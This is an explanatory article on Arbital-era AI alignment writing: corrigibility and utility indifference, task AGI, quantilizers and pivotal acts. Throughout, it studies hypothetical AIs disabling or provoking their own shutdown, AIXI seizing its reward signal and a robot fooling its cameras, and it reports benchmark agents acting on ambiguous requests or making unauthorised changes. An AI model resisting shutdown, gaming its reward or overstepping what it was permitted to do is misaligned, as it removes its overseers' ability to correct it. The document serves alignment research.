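# "Don't try to solve the entire alignment problem": Arbital's advice to researchers and its case for a limited first AGI

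## The Arbital page and its advice to newcomers (2016)

Arbital's *Don't try to solve the entire alignment problem* advises people who have just begun to think about how to make advanced AI safe. Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote the page, which was online by June 2016. The alignment problem is how to get an artificial general intelligence (AGI) to pursue what its makers intend without catastrophic side effects. An AGI is an AI that can reason and act across most domains at least as well as people. Yudkowsky worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), formerly the Singularity Institute, in Berkeley, California, and had been writing about the problem for more than a decade.

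Yudkowsky pitched the idea for Arbital, a website for explanations, to Alexei Andreev in 2014, and Andreev built it. Andreev (2015), in *Arbital*, describes it as a collaborative platform for intuitive explanations, at that stage mainly of mathematics. Yudkowsky also used it to write about alignment, the subject of most of the roughly quarter of a million words he contributed. Work on the site stopped in 2017, and the forum LessWrong later took over its public pages.

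Some vocabulary on those pages comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. An oracle is a system that answers questions. A genie carries out a series of human orders, each achievable with bounded effort and resources. Arbital calls this a "task-directed AGI", or task AGI. A sovereign acts on its own in pursuit of open-ended, long-term goals. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposed that a sovereign pursue what people would agree in wanting if they knew more, had thought longer and were closer to the people they wish they were. Under this proposal, if those extrapolated wishes are too chaotic to predict, the AI should call a programmer or shut itself down rather than guess.

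### What the page advises

Yudkowsky criticises a habit he had seen many times, in which someone new to the alignment problem comes up within minutes with a single idea meant to solve all of it. The idea may be a simple utility function (a rule that scores outcomes, which the AI then tries to maximise), a development strategy, a guideline for everyone to follow, or a large diagram of boxes and lines. The person believes it is enough to secure nearly all the good that superintelligent machines could do. Yudkowsky admits that he cannot say what is wrong with an idea he has not seen, but he has "a strong prior against it".

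He suggests that the newcomer first read what people in the field regard as the standard difficulties, and then pick a single subproblem. A contribution counts even if it doesn't solve the subproblem, as long as it adds something nonobvious that nobody knew before. He also allows for broad new approaches, suggesting that anyone who has one could walk through exactly how it handles one clearly identified subproblem.

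Yudkowsky advises newcomers to aim for a claim stated so crisply that, if it is wrong, somebody else could "shoot it down today". A vague claim might take twenty years to fail, and he thinks discussion of it stalls at "does not / does too". He also recommends looking for flaws in existing proposals before inventing new ones. Most proposals fail, so a critic probably starts from a true premise (this proposal is broken or incomplete) and an inventor from a false one.

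The parent page on Arbital, *AI safety mindset*, has a good example of why crispness is useful. Marcus Hutter's AIXI is a mathematical design for a general intelligence with unlimited computing power, which acts to maximise a numerical reward signal. Hutter imagined that its makers would control the signal and use it to train the machine. His student Nick Hay pointed out that AIXI would collect more reward by seizing control of the signal from them. Because the design was fully formal, nobody could reply that they had meant something else. Jürgen Schmidhuber suggested that an AI might do science and make art if its goal were to compress its sensory data better. His suggestion has a similar weakness, since such an AI would score higher still by setting up devices that encrypt long strings of zeros and then reveal the key. Schmidhuber may not have searched hard for ways his own idea could fail.

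*AI safety mindset* compares that reluctance to one familiar from cryptography. Philip Zimmermann, who wrote the encryption program PGP, devised what he thought was an unbreakable cipher as a student and later found it in textbooks as a homework exercise. The comparison is imperfect, because a cipher always faces an adversary and a well-designed AI should never become one. But AI designers can misjudge their own work even without an adversary.

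Yudkowsky also offers a psychological explanation from the psychologist Robyn Dawes. People find better solutions when they discuss a problem thoroughly before anyone proposes an answer, and Dawes observed that they break this rule more often as problems get harder. *Hold Off On Proposing Solutions* (Yudkowsky, 2007) had already applied this to AI and made the same complaint about people who settle the whole matter in fifteen seconds. Yudkowsky cites no study for it on the Arbital page, but the advice does not depend on one. He also gives a more practical warning that everyone in the field has already sat through a dozen terrible "Total Solutions" and will seldom engage with another unless its author shows some awareness of the usual obstacles.

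Yudkowsky argues on companion pages, not on this one, that the first AGI should be a task AGI and not a sovereign. Those pages also list task AGI subproblems of about the size he recommends here. He revised this page at least once, after a reader objected to its manner, and a phrase the reader quoted ("most of the respect in the field") no longer appears. The edits he described were to tone and intended audience.

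### Utility indifference, the page's own example

Yudkowsky names utility indifference, an idea from the study of corrigibility, among the failed proposals worth studying. An AI is corrigible if it lets its operators correct it or shut it down and does not work against them. This is hard to achieve because almost any goal gives a capable agent a reason to stay switched on. A machine that makes paperclips, for example, will make fewer of them once it is off. Writing a shutdown routine into the code is not enough; the agent's goals also have to favour keeping it. As Arbital's *Utility indifference* explains, an agent able to rewrite itself would delete a routine that lowers its expected score.

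In *Utility indifference* (2010), Stuart Armstrong imagined a guard with a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first hint of defection. A clever AI would target the detonator or the guard. Armstrong proposed making the AI indifferent to the explosion, so that it had no reason to do either.

In *Corrigibility* (2015), Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues put the idea into a small model. The agent acts once, the programmers either press a shutdown button or leave it alone, and the agent acts again. A satisfactory agent would shut down if they pressed the button and pursue its normal goal if they didn't. It would neither prevent nor provoke the press, and any successors it built would obey the button too.

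The obvious design uses one score, *N*, for normal operation if nobody presses the button, and another, *S*, for shutting down if somebody does. Suppose the agent expects 100 from carrying on and 10 from shutting down, with an even chance of a press. If it leaves the programmers alone, it expects 55 on average. If it can disable the button and doing so lowers its score by 1, it gets 99, so it disables the button. If the shutdown score is 1,000 instead, the agent gains by getting itself shut down, if necessary by behaving badly enough to alarm the programmers into pressing the button.

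The remedy is to add 90 to the shutdown score, so that both branches are worth 100. A constant 90 will not do for long, however. If the agent wins a lottery and now expects 500 from carrying on, it again has a reason to protect itself; if its prospects collapse to 20, it will want the button pressed. Soares and colleagues therefore let the correction, *f*, depend on the action *a* that the agent takes first:

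*U* = *N*, if there is no press

*U* = *S* + *f*(*a*), if there is a press

*f*(*a*) = E[*N* | no press; *a*] − E[*S* | press; *a*]

Here E is the average the agent expects, given its action and whether the button is pressed. With the starting numbers, *f* is 100 − 10 = 90. Once the programmers have pressed the button, *f* is fixed because the agent has already taken its first action, so the agent chooses by *S* alone and shuts down. Before a press, the two branches are worth the same whatever the agent does, and Soares and colleagues prove that it will not accept any loss on *N* to change the odds of a press.

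The same proof shows that the proposal fails. Suppose the agent is writing software for heavy machinery on a building site. It can do extra work, scored at −1, to make the machines halt safely when somebody presses the button. If it skips that work, pressing the button would lead to disaster, scored at −1,000.

| Software | Expected *N* with no press | Expected *S* after a press | Correction *f* | Total after a press |
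|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machines ignore the button | 100 | −1,000 | 1,100 | 100 |
| Machines obey the button | 99 | 10 | 89 | 99 |

The agent skips the step because doing so raises its score by 1, even if somebody tries to shut it down. A worse disaster doesn't change this, since the correction grows to cancel it. The agent will give up nothing to keep its off switch working, either in its machines or in its own rewritten code. Arbital traces a similar fault in Armstrong's original proposal to the minus sign in front of the shutdown score, which turns harm counted in that score into a bonus. According to Soares and colleagues, a later version by Armstrong avoids this failure but leaves the agent acting on false beliefs and taking bad gambles.

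Their own version also has a problem with gambles. Let *N* be 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. An agent that only watches expects 5. An agent that first builds a small arm to press the button on tails expects 10, because the button now goes unpressed only when the coin lands heads, and the correction raises the value of the outcome where it is pressed to match. The agent behaves as though nobody will ever press the button, and as though a promise to press it after bad news could prevent the bad news. Soares and colleagues thought a different treatment of counterfactuals might fix this. They were less hopeful about the neglected off switch, because an agent that behaves exactly like an *N*-maximiser until the press has no reason to put resources into what happens afterwards.

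Other attempts have run into similar trouble. One gives the two scores fixed weights, say three quarters and one quarter, regardless of how likely a press is. Arbital's test case is an asteroid with a 99% chance of hitting Earth. The AI takes control of the button and resolves to press it only if the asteroid hits. The asteroid then misses in every world without a press, so the AI calculates that the danger has shrunk. Chris Olah and Jessica Taylor considered having the agent look for an action that is best given some probability of a press and that also produces that probability. In the asteroid case there may be no such action. Resolving to press on impact makes a press 99% likely, at which point the opposite resolution looks better, and adopting that one makes the first look better again. Their actual proposal cut the causal link between asteroid and button inside the calculation, but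 the suspicion on Arbital was that such an agent might end up treating the real world as nearly impossible.

Armstrong and Laurent Orseau made more progress by narrowing the problem. They considered learning agents that cannot modify themselves, and asked only whether such agents learn to prevent interruptions. Agents using Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each situation from the best move available, do not, because interruptions do not change that estimate. Agents using Sarsa, which learns from the rewards they actually receive, can come to avoid situations that precede an interruption, but a simple change to the algorithm fixes this.

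This is reasonable support for Yudkowsky's method, since anyone who can follow the algebra can check the flaw without waiting twenty years. It lends less support to the choice of subproblem. In 2015 Soares and colleagues had no design that met all their requirements, and they thought it quite likely that the eventual theory of corrigibility would "look nothing like" their framework of combined utility functions.

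### The argument in the comments

The sharpest criticism of the page appears underneath it and was almost certainly written by Paul Christiano. Christiano, an alignment researcher, proposed act-based agents as an alternative to MIRI's approach. An act-based agent is an AI that takes the actions it predicts its user would approve of or choose. The reply to the criticism treats this proposal as the critic's own. The reply's writer also mentions editing the page and what the page was for, which suggests that Yudkowsky wrote the reply.

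Christiano shared the worry that newcomers would reinvent existing ideas. But he thought the page was at serious risk of seeming condescending and was unsuitable for a machine learning researcher new to the subject, even if it might suit a casual commenter on LessWrong. He wrote that MIRI risked overlooking how much more the wider research community knew about doing good research. Each side ignored the other partly because it was being ignored itself. Arbital's format made things worse because pages carried no author's name and read as consensus, so irritated readers could blame only the site.

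Christiano objected to the advice itself because several plausible approaches would look to MIRI like attempts at "solving everything at once". He named act-based agents and inverse reinforcement learning, in which an AI infers what people want from how they behave. The parts of these approaches do not match MIRI's list of subproblems. For comparison, he imagined a community that thinks AI safety is about robots hurting people, offending them or stealing things. A visitor says the community needs a better account of logical uncertainty (how to assign probabilities to mathematical statements not yet proved or refuted) and lays out a long agenda. The community tells the visitor to start with a subproblem, such as preventing robots from injuring people. Christiano conceded that the comparison was unfair.

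Yudkowsky conceded that the page's presentation was "problematic in present form" and said his colleague Rob Bensinger should probably rewrite it. He said he had been trying too hard to rescue the fifteen-second solvers, some of them prestigious people, and asked what Christiano would do about them instead. He suspected that act-based agency claimed to solve too much with too simple an idea. But Christiano had stated it in a form others could criticise, and Yudkowsky wrote that "building a persistent edifice and defending it in detail is fine". He added that MIRI had never meant its own technical agenda as a complete solution either.

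Christiano asked for an example of a proposal that a newcomer could usefully attack, because criticising a result on logical uncertainty seemed a poor use of time for someone who cared about controlling AI. Yudkowsky suggested utility indifference, which answered the request, but he did not respond to the parable. His concession about act-based agents means that a large proposal is acceptable if it is open to refutation, and this is a better rule than the one in the page's title. A newcomer who follows the title and picks one subproblem also accepts somebody's view of how the whole problem divides, and in 2016 the people best placed to judge that division did not agree on it.

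## Why the first AGI should only do limited tasks, and what that requires (2015 to 2017)

For about a decade, MIRI's plan for the first AGI was a sovereign that would carry out coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), the goal Yudkowsky had proposed in 2004. By 2016 Yudkowsky thought this was much too hard for a first attempt. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* recommends building a task AGI first, and keeps CEV as a goal that a project might agree on for its second AI.

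### Why CEV had to wait

A CEV agent would pursue an open-ended mission on its own, so building one involves every difficulty of making an autonomous AI safe. Its goal is also recursive, because the AI has to work out what people would want it to do if they knew everything it knew. Even deciding what counts as "knowing more" involves value judgments. The programmers might have to teach an AI to understand what they mean, and then tell it to carry out CEV. CEV would then depend on the AI's understanding of human intentions, which would depend on a system for learning goals, and all of it would have to work the first time.

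Yudkowsky thought CEV could be a good first target only if it turned out to be formally simpler than it looked and AGI was unusually far away. If AGI was twenty years away or less, he preferred a task AGI that would perform a fairly simple pivotal act, meaning an action large enough to end the immediate danger from other AGI projects.

CEV would still be useful as something to agree on in advance. Two physicists who disagree about the mass of the electron will each object to an AI programmed with the other's figure, but both may accept an AI that weighs the evidence. Similarly, people with different values might accept CEV before anyone knows what it would recommend. They could then set up checks to ensure that whoever later runs the project keeps to the agreement.

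MIRI never fully explained why it changed its mind. A reader of its 2017 strategy announcement complained about this and noted that Wei Dai had too. Another reader later suggested that, because of deep learning, MIRI had come to think fairly brute-force methods could produce AGI without a deep theory of thought, and so sooner than expected. That fits Yudkowsky's remark about twenty years, but it isn't MIRI's own account.

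### What a task AGI gains and costs

Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* gives four reasons why a task AGI might be easier to make safe. The AI can ask its user questions before and during the work, provided it notices that something is ambiguous. It needs only enough power for the job, whereas a sovereign would presumably improve itself as far as it could. Keeping an AI at that limited level raises safety problems of its own, however. A task also ends after a bounded amount of effort, as long as the designers do not score it in a way that keeps rewarding more effort. Finally, it may be easier to explain "cure cancer", including not killing the patients, than to explain everything people value. Arbital estimates that these advantages together might only reduce the problem from "impossibly difficult" to "insanely difficult".

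The acknowledged drawback of a task AGI is moral hazard. Its users face temptation every time they give it an order, whereas the makers of a sovereign face it mainly during development, before they have any special power over other people. One purpose of CEV was to keep this temptation small, so switching to a task AGI gave up some of the protection that had made CEV attractive.

Yudkowsky also advised people to think about sovereigns first, even though he did not want anyone to build one first. Someone who starts with a sovereign is more likely to list all the problems, and less likely to dismiss one too early, than someone who starts with a task AGI. They can then check which problems a particular task AGI makes easier. This is a lot to ask of a newcomer, whom he had told to pick one subproblem.

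Arbital's *Minimality principle* argues that the first AGI should carry out the least dangerous plan that stops the next AGIs from destroying the world six months later, because a slightly more powerful AGI is slightly more dangerous. The danger to minimise is in the thinking the plan requires of the AI, so the plan's physical steps may still look drastic. For example, a campaign to win over governments could be more dangerous than a huge engineering project, even though it sounds tamer, if it requires detailed models of human minds. One proposed kind of task AGI, the "behaviorist genie", would know a lot about materials and machines but very little about minds.

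The principle applies inside the AI as well. If it is dangerous for an AI to search for strategies across every field of knowledge at once, it should do most of its routine work by searching within one field. Wider searches should be rare and visible to the programmers, who would have to permit each one and check the results before going on.

### Painting the cars pink

Arbital's *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI* works from one example, an order to paint every car on Earth pink. The AI should do that and stop. It should not fill the reachable universe with tiny pink cars, paint everything pink in case some of it counts as a car, use cheap white paint under pink light, or run over people standing in the way.

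The programmers first have to convey the goal to the AI. If they hold a picture of a pink car up to a webcam, the AI receives only pixels, which fit several goals, such as more pink pixels or more people taking pictures of cars. A commenter passed on a small real example from the roboticist Chelsea Finn. Her robot had learned to recognise when a block was in a slot, and then to produce whatever it would recognise as success. It held the block in a position that looked right to its cameras but was far from the slot. Adding data on the position of the robot's joints seems to have fixed the problem. In MIRI's 2016 research agenda, *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues doubted that adding sensors would keep working against highly capable systems. They wanted goals that refer to the state of the world, so that a system would gain nothing by fooling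 every sensor at once.

Conservative concepts are meant to keep the AI close to its examples. Suppose 3, 5, 13 and 19 belong to a category, and 4, 14 and 28 do not. "All odd numbers" is a simple rule that fits, but it also admits 1,000,001. "All odd numbers between 3 and 19" is nearly as simple and admits far less. A list of the four numbers would be even narrower, but an AI that learned it could never produce a new instance. An AI with a conservative concept of painting cars would use paints and methods like those in its examples, so nobody would need to think of poisonous paint in advance and label it as wrong. Taylor and colleagues were not sure that this intuition corresponds to a single, well-defined notion.

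Sometimes the training examples fit two simple ideas equally well. In an old machine-learning parable, all the photographs of camouflaged tanks were taken on sunny days and those of empty forest on cloudy ones, so the system learned to detect sunshine. An AI that identified such ambiguous inductions would notice that "tanks" and "bright pictures" both fit, and ask the user which one they meant.

Current systems often fail to ask when a request is ambiguous. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested eleven language models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on 201 office tasks. In one task, the user asks the model to forward Alice's "Q3 Plan" email, but there are two emails from Alice with that subject. The models had instructions to ask about ambiguous requests, but in 38.8% of the runs on ambiguous tasks they acted without asking first. The rate was 10.6% when the target stood more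 or less alone, and 76.1% when it belonged to an email thread, a recurring series of meetings or a similar structure. The first advantage of a task AGI depends on its noticing the ambiguity, and these results suggest that this can't be taken for granted. Even when the request was clear and the model did what the user wanted, it made some unauthorised change 4.1% of the time.

The subproblem of low impact concerns such changes. "Bad impact" depends on everything people care about, and Yudkowsky hoped that "big impact" would be much simpler to define. An AI that avoided all big impacts, or checked them with its user, would avoid the bad ones too. But a crude measure of impact could lead the AI to behave strangely. It might freeze everything in reach so that nothing changes, or alter people's brains so that they never notice their cars are pink. Stuart Armstrong and Benjamin Levinstein had proposed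 comparing how a few key features of the world would turn out if the AI acted and if it did nothing. Taylor and colleagues objected that an AI told to build a house could then improve its score by keeping the owner out, since living there would affect the owner's career and the local economy. They suggested exempting effects that follow from achieving the goal itself, but acknowledged that some of those are also unwanted, such as the collapse of a badly designed house.

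Later researchers have made some progress. The best-known measure, attainable utility preservation, penalises an action for how much it changes the agent's ability to pursue a range of other goals, compared with doing nothing. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) uses it in part of a formal proof, to rule out irreversible actions that honest communication alone would not prevent. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) found existing impact measures limited to fairly simple environments such as grid worlds, partly because they require the environment's state to be observable. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) extended the penalty to language-model agents by using scores from other evaluators, so it is as much a form of supervision as a measure of impact. None of this work provides a general definition of "big impact" that would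 let an AI paint the world's cars and leave everything else alone.

The AI also needs an abort button. If it has built nanomachines to do the painting, pressing the button must stop them too. Arbital defines an abortable plan as one that the AI can turn into a low-impact plan fairly quickly at any moment, assuming a sound measure of impact. Soares and colleagues' building-site agent, which saved effort by leaving out the machines' off switch, would fail this test. Arbital's *Safe plan identification and verification* adds that before relying on a plan, the user must be able to confirm through further questions that it is acceptable.

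### Getting an AI to stop trying

Even with a good impact measure, an AI might take low impact itself to an absurd extreme. Arbital's *Mild optimization* instead describes an AI that paints one car pink and stops, without trying to improve the twentieth decimal place of its score.

The obvious candidate is a satisficer, which accepts any plan that clears a threshold, but its rule doesn't penalise excessive effort. If it is told to make at least 1,234,567 paperclips with a 99.9% chance of success, the first plan it considers might be to make as many paperclips as physics allows, and it would accept that plan. It might also rewrite itself as a maximiser, because a maximiser would clear the threshold too.

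Limiting an agent's reward does not guarantee that it will stay on task either. In *Satisfied, Not Solving*, Metoyer (2026) trained agents in a small simulated world to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. The agents also earned a bonus, capped at 0.75 per attempt, for relieving three artificial "needs". When they were given an action that reset the needs directly, a standard learning algorithm mastered the task in only 2 of 80 runs, compared with 71 of 80 without it. The best policy would have used the reset once or twice and still reached the goal, so the problem lay in how the agents learned. The failure was harmless, since the agents mostly acted at random, and a penalty of 0.1 for each use of the reset restored success in every run.

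Jessica Taylor's quantilizer is a more careful attempt at mild optimisation. It starts from a trusted distribution of actions, *γ*, for example the actions a person might take, weighted by how likely the person is to take them. The quantilizer ranks these by expected utility and picks at random from the top fraction *q*. This can make any single action at most 1/*q* times as likely as it was under *γ*. For any cost *c* that is never negative, including one the designers have not thought of, it follows that

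E[*c* | quantilizer] ≤ (1/*q*) × E[*c* | *γ*]

MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains that picking from the top 10% does at most ten times as much harm on average as following *γ*, and picking from the top 1% at most a hundred times as much. No other rule with the same bound on harm performs better. The bound also applies to building a maximiser, the trick that defeats the satisficer. If people almost never respond to a task that way, a quantilizer with a moderate *q* will rarely do so.

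Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely plans, and one of them is a disaster that gets the highest score because the AI's utility function is flawed.

| How the AI chooses | Plans it chooses from | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Follows *γ* | 1,000 | 0.1% |
| Quantilizer, *q* = 0.1 | 100 | 1% |
| Quantilizer, *q* = 0.01 | 10 | 10% |
| Quantilizer, *q* = 0.001 | 1 | 100% |

In the last row the quantilizer has become a maximiser. A designer would therefore like a large *q*, but a large *q* works only if good plans are common in *γ*. If one human plan in a million would work, *q* has to be about a millionth, and the bound then allows a million times the usual cost. Taylor and colleagues saw the main problem as finding a distribution that is safe to sample from and whose top 1% would probably succeed. That is hard to do for a pivotal act, because people would hardly need an AGI if they often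 came up with workable plans themselves. Repetition also weakens the guarantee. If a disaster takes ten choices in a row and the AI quantilizes each one separately at *q* = 0.1, the factor of ten becomes ten billion.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, does not expect satisficers or quantilizers to be worthwhile, because they weaken an AI's planning in general. It is more favourable to the task AGI's other restrictions. It suggests giving AI systems well-scoped tasks and a clearly limited set of resources, and argues that this gives up little of value, since curing diseases requires expertise more than full autonomy. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) offers some theoretical support for limiting an AI's power. It proves that a capable enough agent maximising an imperfect stand-in for what people want will cause a catastrophe,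 unless the stand-in carries an astronomical amount of information. With a modest amount of information, an agent whose capabilities are suitably constrained can still improve on the present. Designers would have to find the right level of capability for a real machine, and Yudkowsky's plan also requires that level to be high enough for a pivotal act.

### Does a human have to give the orders?

In the comments on the task AGI page, Christiano questioned whether the AI should have to ask. His act-based agents also work on short-term projects and respect people's wishes about how to carry them out, but they predict the user's instructions. He proposed a test case called a pseudo-genie, which is based on any genie that is safe with human involvement. Where the original genie would consult a person, the pseudo-genie usually predicts the answer and acts on it, and only occasionally asks. Christiano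 claimed that the pseudo-genie would cause a catastrophe only if it predicted wrongly or if the original genie would have caused one too.

Christiano thought the genie would add very little safety and require a ruinous amount of human effort. A person must make every medium- or long-term decision, and will need help from other AI systems to make those decisions well. Those systems also need human decisions, so the demand for human effort could grow exponentially. He also doubted that an AI could follow an instruction like "do no harm" without already being good at predicting what its user would call harm.

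Yudkowsky replied that one of the two abilities might be far harder than the other. A cautious, low-impact genie could make a burrito without predicting what people would think about the long-term effects of AI burrito-making on society. It would try not to change things needlessly, and would report the large effects it expected so someone could check them. It might ask some unnecessary questions and avoid some harmless effects, but it would not need a complete account of human values.

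Christiano answered that mistakes about people would mostly be harmless. He was worried about machines that competently pursue alien goals, not ones that slightly misjudge their users. He thought a machine would not need a subtle theory of value to predict that a user will not give orders that lead to the user's own death. Yudkowsky thought this took the hard part for granted. An AI that searches for proposals its user will approve might find one that would kill the user and correctly predict that the user would approve it by mistake.

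They came close to agreeing about the pseudo-genie itself. Yudkowsky mostly accepted Christiano's claim, as long as a "good" prediction meant one that was correct, not just reasonable given past evidence. He imagined ten barrels that only the human can look into. The first nine hold red balls, so the AI predicts "red" for the tenth, which holds white ones. The guess is sensible, but the human can see that it is obviously and badly wrong. He also worried about small errors adding up. If a user would raise some vital objection about once in a hundred rounds, "no objection" is the best guess on each round, so an AI that always makes the best guess will never hear the objection.

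They still disagreed about how well an early AGI could predict people. Yudkowsky expected that most genies worth building could not do so reliably at the most critical moments, and he wanted a human in the loop at those moments. He compared the project to a space shuttle, which one faulty seal can destroy, and suspected that Christiano dreaded small structural faults less than he did. Christiano thought their practical disagreements were more about how to do research. He wanted to turn nearly all of the pink-car subproblems into learning problems, in which a user rejects plans with huge side effects and the AI learns to avoid such plans. Researchers could then find out which parts were hard. Yudkowsky feared that they might find out too late, but he did not object to trying both approaches in parallel.

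*MONA* (2025) came closest to testing Christiano's side. It describes agents that learn from the immediate results of each step and an overseer's judgment of how promising the step looks, but never from much later outcomes. In one experiment, a language model writes tests for a program and then writes the program. Training on the final result alone can reward the model for writing tests that are easy to cheat. The method prevented this cheating, because an overseer has no reason to approve of useless tests, even without spotting the trick. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* traces the use of approval back to Christiano and calls this a notable exception among methods that developers have mostly not tried on frontier systems. It also warns that a highly powerful agent could still exploit the overseer's approval, as Yudkowsky objected in 2016.

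## Pivotal acts: what the limited AGI would be for, and the objections (2015 to 2024)

Yudkowsky wanted a task AGI for a pivotal act, which Arbital's *Pivotal act* defines as an action that will make "a large positive difference a billion years later". In practice, this means an action that secures a good future or drastically raises the chance of one. The opposite is an existential catastrophe, such as an AI turning everything within reach into paperclips.

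### A deliberately narrow definition

Arbital calls "pivotal act" a guarded term because Yudkowsky expected people to stretch it. Suppose a funder who fears human extinction offers grants for AI safety. A researcher applies to study how robotic vehicles will put truckers out of work, a much easier paper to finish than one on controlling a superintelligence. The researcher argues that unemployment slows growth, slow growth makes countries hostile, and hostile countries are more likely to start an AI arms race. Each step might be true, but trucking jobs are only one of many influences on growth, so their effect on the risk of an arms race is tiny. Yudkowsky accepted that a rough category like "pivotal" would be unnecessary if anyone could calculate how much each project helps, but he didn't think anyone could.

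A machine that only proves theorems does not qualify as pivotal. Arbital imagines a tightly confined oracle whose operators choose a statement in advance. A program checks the oracle's formal proof, and the proof is then thrown away unread, so the operators learn only that the statement is provable. This would help mathematics, and mathematics helps alignment research, but so do many other things. Arbital adds that if somebody found a use for the oracle that changed the whole situation, MIRI would make it a high priority.

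Uploading fifty researchers does qualify as a pivotal act. In this example, a behaviorist genie builds a device that scans human brains and runs them as software. The operators run the fifty uploads at 10,000 times normal speed, so together they do 500,000 researcher-years of work in one calendar year. They might still fail to solve the alignment problem, but without the genie the researchers couldn't be uploaded, and they would be racing the rest of the world with no time to check their work.

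The figure of 500,000 slightly overstates the plan's value. Fifty people have fewer ideas and more shared blind spots than a large profession does. Experiments outside the simulation would also still run at ordinary speed, so a one-day test would seem to the uploads to last 27 years.

Yudkowsky compares the situation to dealing from a deck in which the aces are superintelligences, red for good and black for bad. A card that raises the share of red aces from 10% to 90% is pivotal, but one that raises it from 50% to 51% is "highly desirable, but not pivotal". Arbital gives no cut-off between the two, and treats a world government that closely monitors dangerous technologies as borderline.

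The designers of a limited AI need to find a pivotal act that it can perform without most of the dangerous abilities. Google Maps is safe, but nobody can use it to stop a hostile superintelligence.

### The Riemann hypothesis

Arbital's examples of events that would not be pivotal include curing cancer, making a billion dollars on the stock market and proving the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns where a certain function equals zero, which helps mathematicians estimate how often prime numbers occur. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with the company's AI model Claude. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language for proofs that computers can check. The Lean and Mathlib communities'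 *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it a day later, after several independent checking programs had accepted it.

The proof did not change who can build a dangerous AGI or what would stop them, so Arbital seems to have classified the event correctly. But it is also evidence of how capable the AI that helped find it is. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Yudkowsky as saying that this was the mathematical result people had most often named in advance as a warning of dangerously advanced AI. Yudkowsky compared it to a company announcing a million tons of uranium enriched to 15%, which is below weapons grade but comes from a process that could go further. He expects the same methods to work on anything with a definite test, including making better AI. The proof suggests that the aces in his deck of cards are close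 to the top, though it is not an ace itself.

Williams suggests that this kind of ability may not extend far beyond mathematics and code. Snider (2026), in *Riemann is Good News For Alignment*, agrees with Yudkowsky that powerful AI is probably near, but does not think the proof makes disaster more likely. Snider considers it lucky that AI became superhuman at research before it could act independently across the wider world. Roughly this order would suit a plan for a limited AGI, though the companies were trying to develop both abilities.

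The proof also doesn't show that AI can do what Arbital wanted from the fifty uploads. The checkers could settle the matter in a day because Lean's mathematical library already contained an expert-vetted statement of the hypothesis. Nobody has a comparable statement of what it means for an AGI to be aligned.

### MIRI's eight steps

MIRI (2017) put the pivotal act into a larger strategy in an appeal to donors, *MIRI's 2017 Fundraiser*. It started from a good long-run future and asked repeatedly how the thing in question would most likely come about:

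1. **Good long-run outcomes.** Humanity works out what the best future would be and brings it about. MIRI thought that people could say very little about this yet, and that anyone who rushed to lock in an answer would probably make catastrophic mistakes.
2. **A stable period.** People therefore need time to improve their judgment and, among other things, to solve the full alignment problem for autonomous AGI.
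3. **An end to the acute risk period.** This is the time during which whoever first builds an unsafe AGI could destroy the world. Nobody can decide carefully about the far future while it lasts.
4. **A risk-mitigating technology.** Somebody uses it to end the acute risk period.
5. **Technological development by task AGI.** MIRI expected AGI to arrive before any other technology that could do the job. A project would use it to automate a fairly small set of science and engineering tasks.
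6. **A "minimal aligned AGI".** In keeping with the minimality principle, its developers give it the bare minimum of capabilities for those tasks.
7. **A capable project that understands its system.** The project needs tight security, trustworthy leadership and a large enough lead to spend time on safety. Its developers also need to know which problems each part of the AGI is working on.
8. **Designs that are easy to align.** Leading researchers steer towards these early, because MIRI expected that most other designs would take years to fix afterwards.

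MIRI did not think that any existing project met all the conditions in step 7. Its own research was aimed at step 8.

Some readers thought the list was MIRI's plan to build AGI. Bensinger's *Two clarifications about "Strategic Background"* explains that the list describes what MIRI would be least surprised to see if things went well. MIRI wanted to help future developers choose better designs and was not trying to develop AGI itself. The list doesn't estimate how likely any step is.

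Others misread "minimal aligned AGI" as "minimally aligned AGI", meaning that developers should do as little safety work as possible before switching it on. Bensinger answered that they should "over-engineer" the system for safety and keep its capabilities to a minimum. A good plan should still work, or fail safely, if the AI turns out much smarter than intended. When a reader asked about running a system with a known flaw at a scale too small for the flaw to matter, the reply was that a project relying heavily on this would be in serious trouble. It is better for an AI never to search for a dangerous solution than to search and fail because it lacks the hardware.

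### From "pivotal event" to "melt all GPUs"

Arbital originally used "pivotal" for anything that would make a large difference a billion years later, including the destruction of humanity. By 2021 most people who used the word meant only good events. Bensinger pointed out that the old definition made it hard to discuss even simple questions like "what is the easiest pivotal act?", because destroying the world is much easier than saving it. With Yudkowsky's agreement, he changed the page on November 16, 2021, so that "pivotal" refers only to good events, "existential catastrophes" to bad ones, and "astronomically significant events" to both.

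The best-known example of a pivotal act is melting or burning all GPUs, the chips companies use to train AI. Yudkowsky used it in *AGI Ruin* (2022), where he also claimed that no AI weak enough to be safe could carry out a pivotal act. He later said he had chosen the example to be frank about how frightening such acts are. Bensinger called it a "toy proposal" and thought it more dangerous than it needed to be. It is also incomplete, because chip factories could make more GPUs, and somebody would have to keep preventing that to end the acute risk period.

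### Critch's objection to planning one

The AI researcher Andrew Critch had met at least a dozen people who seriously believed that the first company with a safe AGI should use it to shut down all the others by force. Critch (2022) argues in *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* that planning to do this causes harm long before anyone has an AGI. Other institutions will not want to cooperate with a company that plans to sabotage them. The company's own staff will start to distrust each other as it grows, and once they have a powerful technology they will feel pressure to use it before a competitor can stop them. Former employees will tell rival companies about the plan, and those companies will fear for their own safety and race harder.

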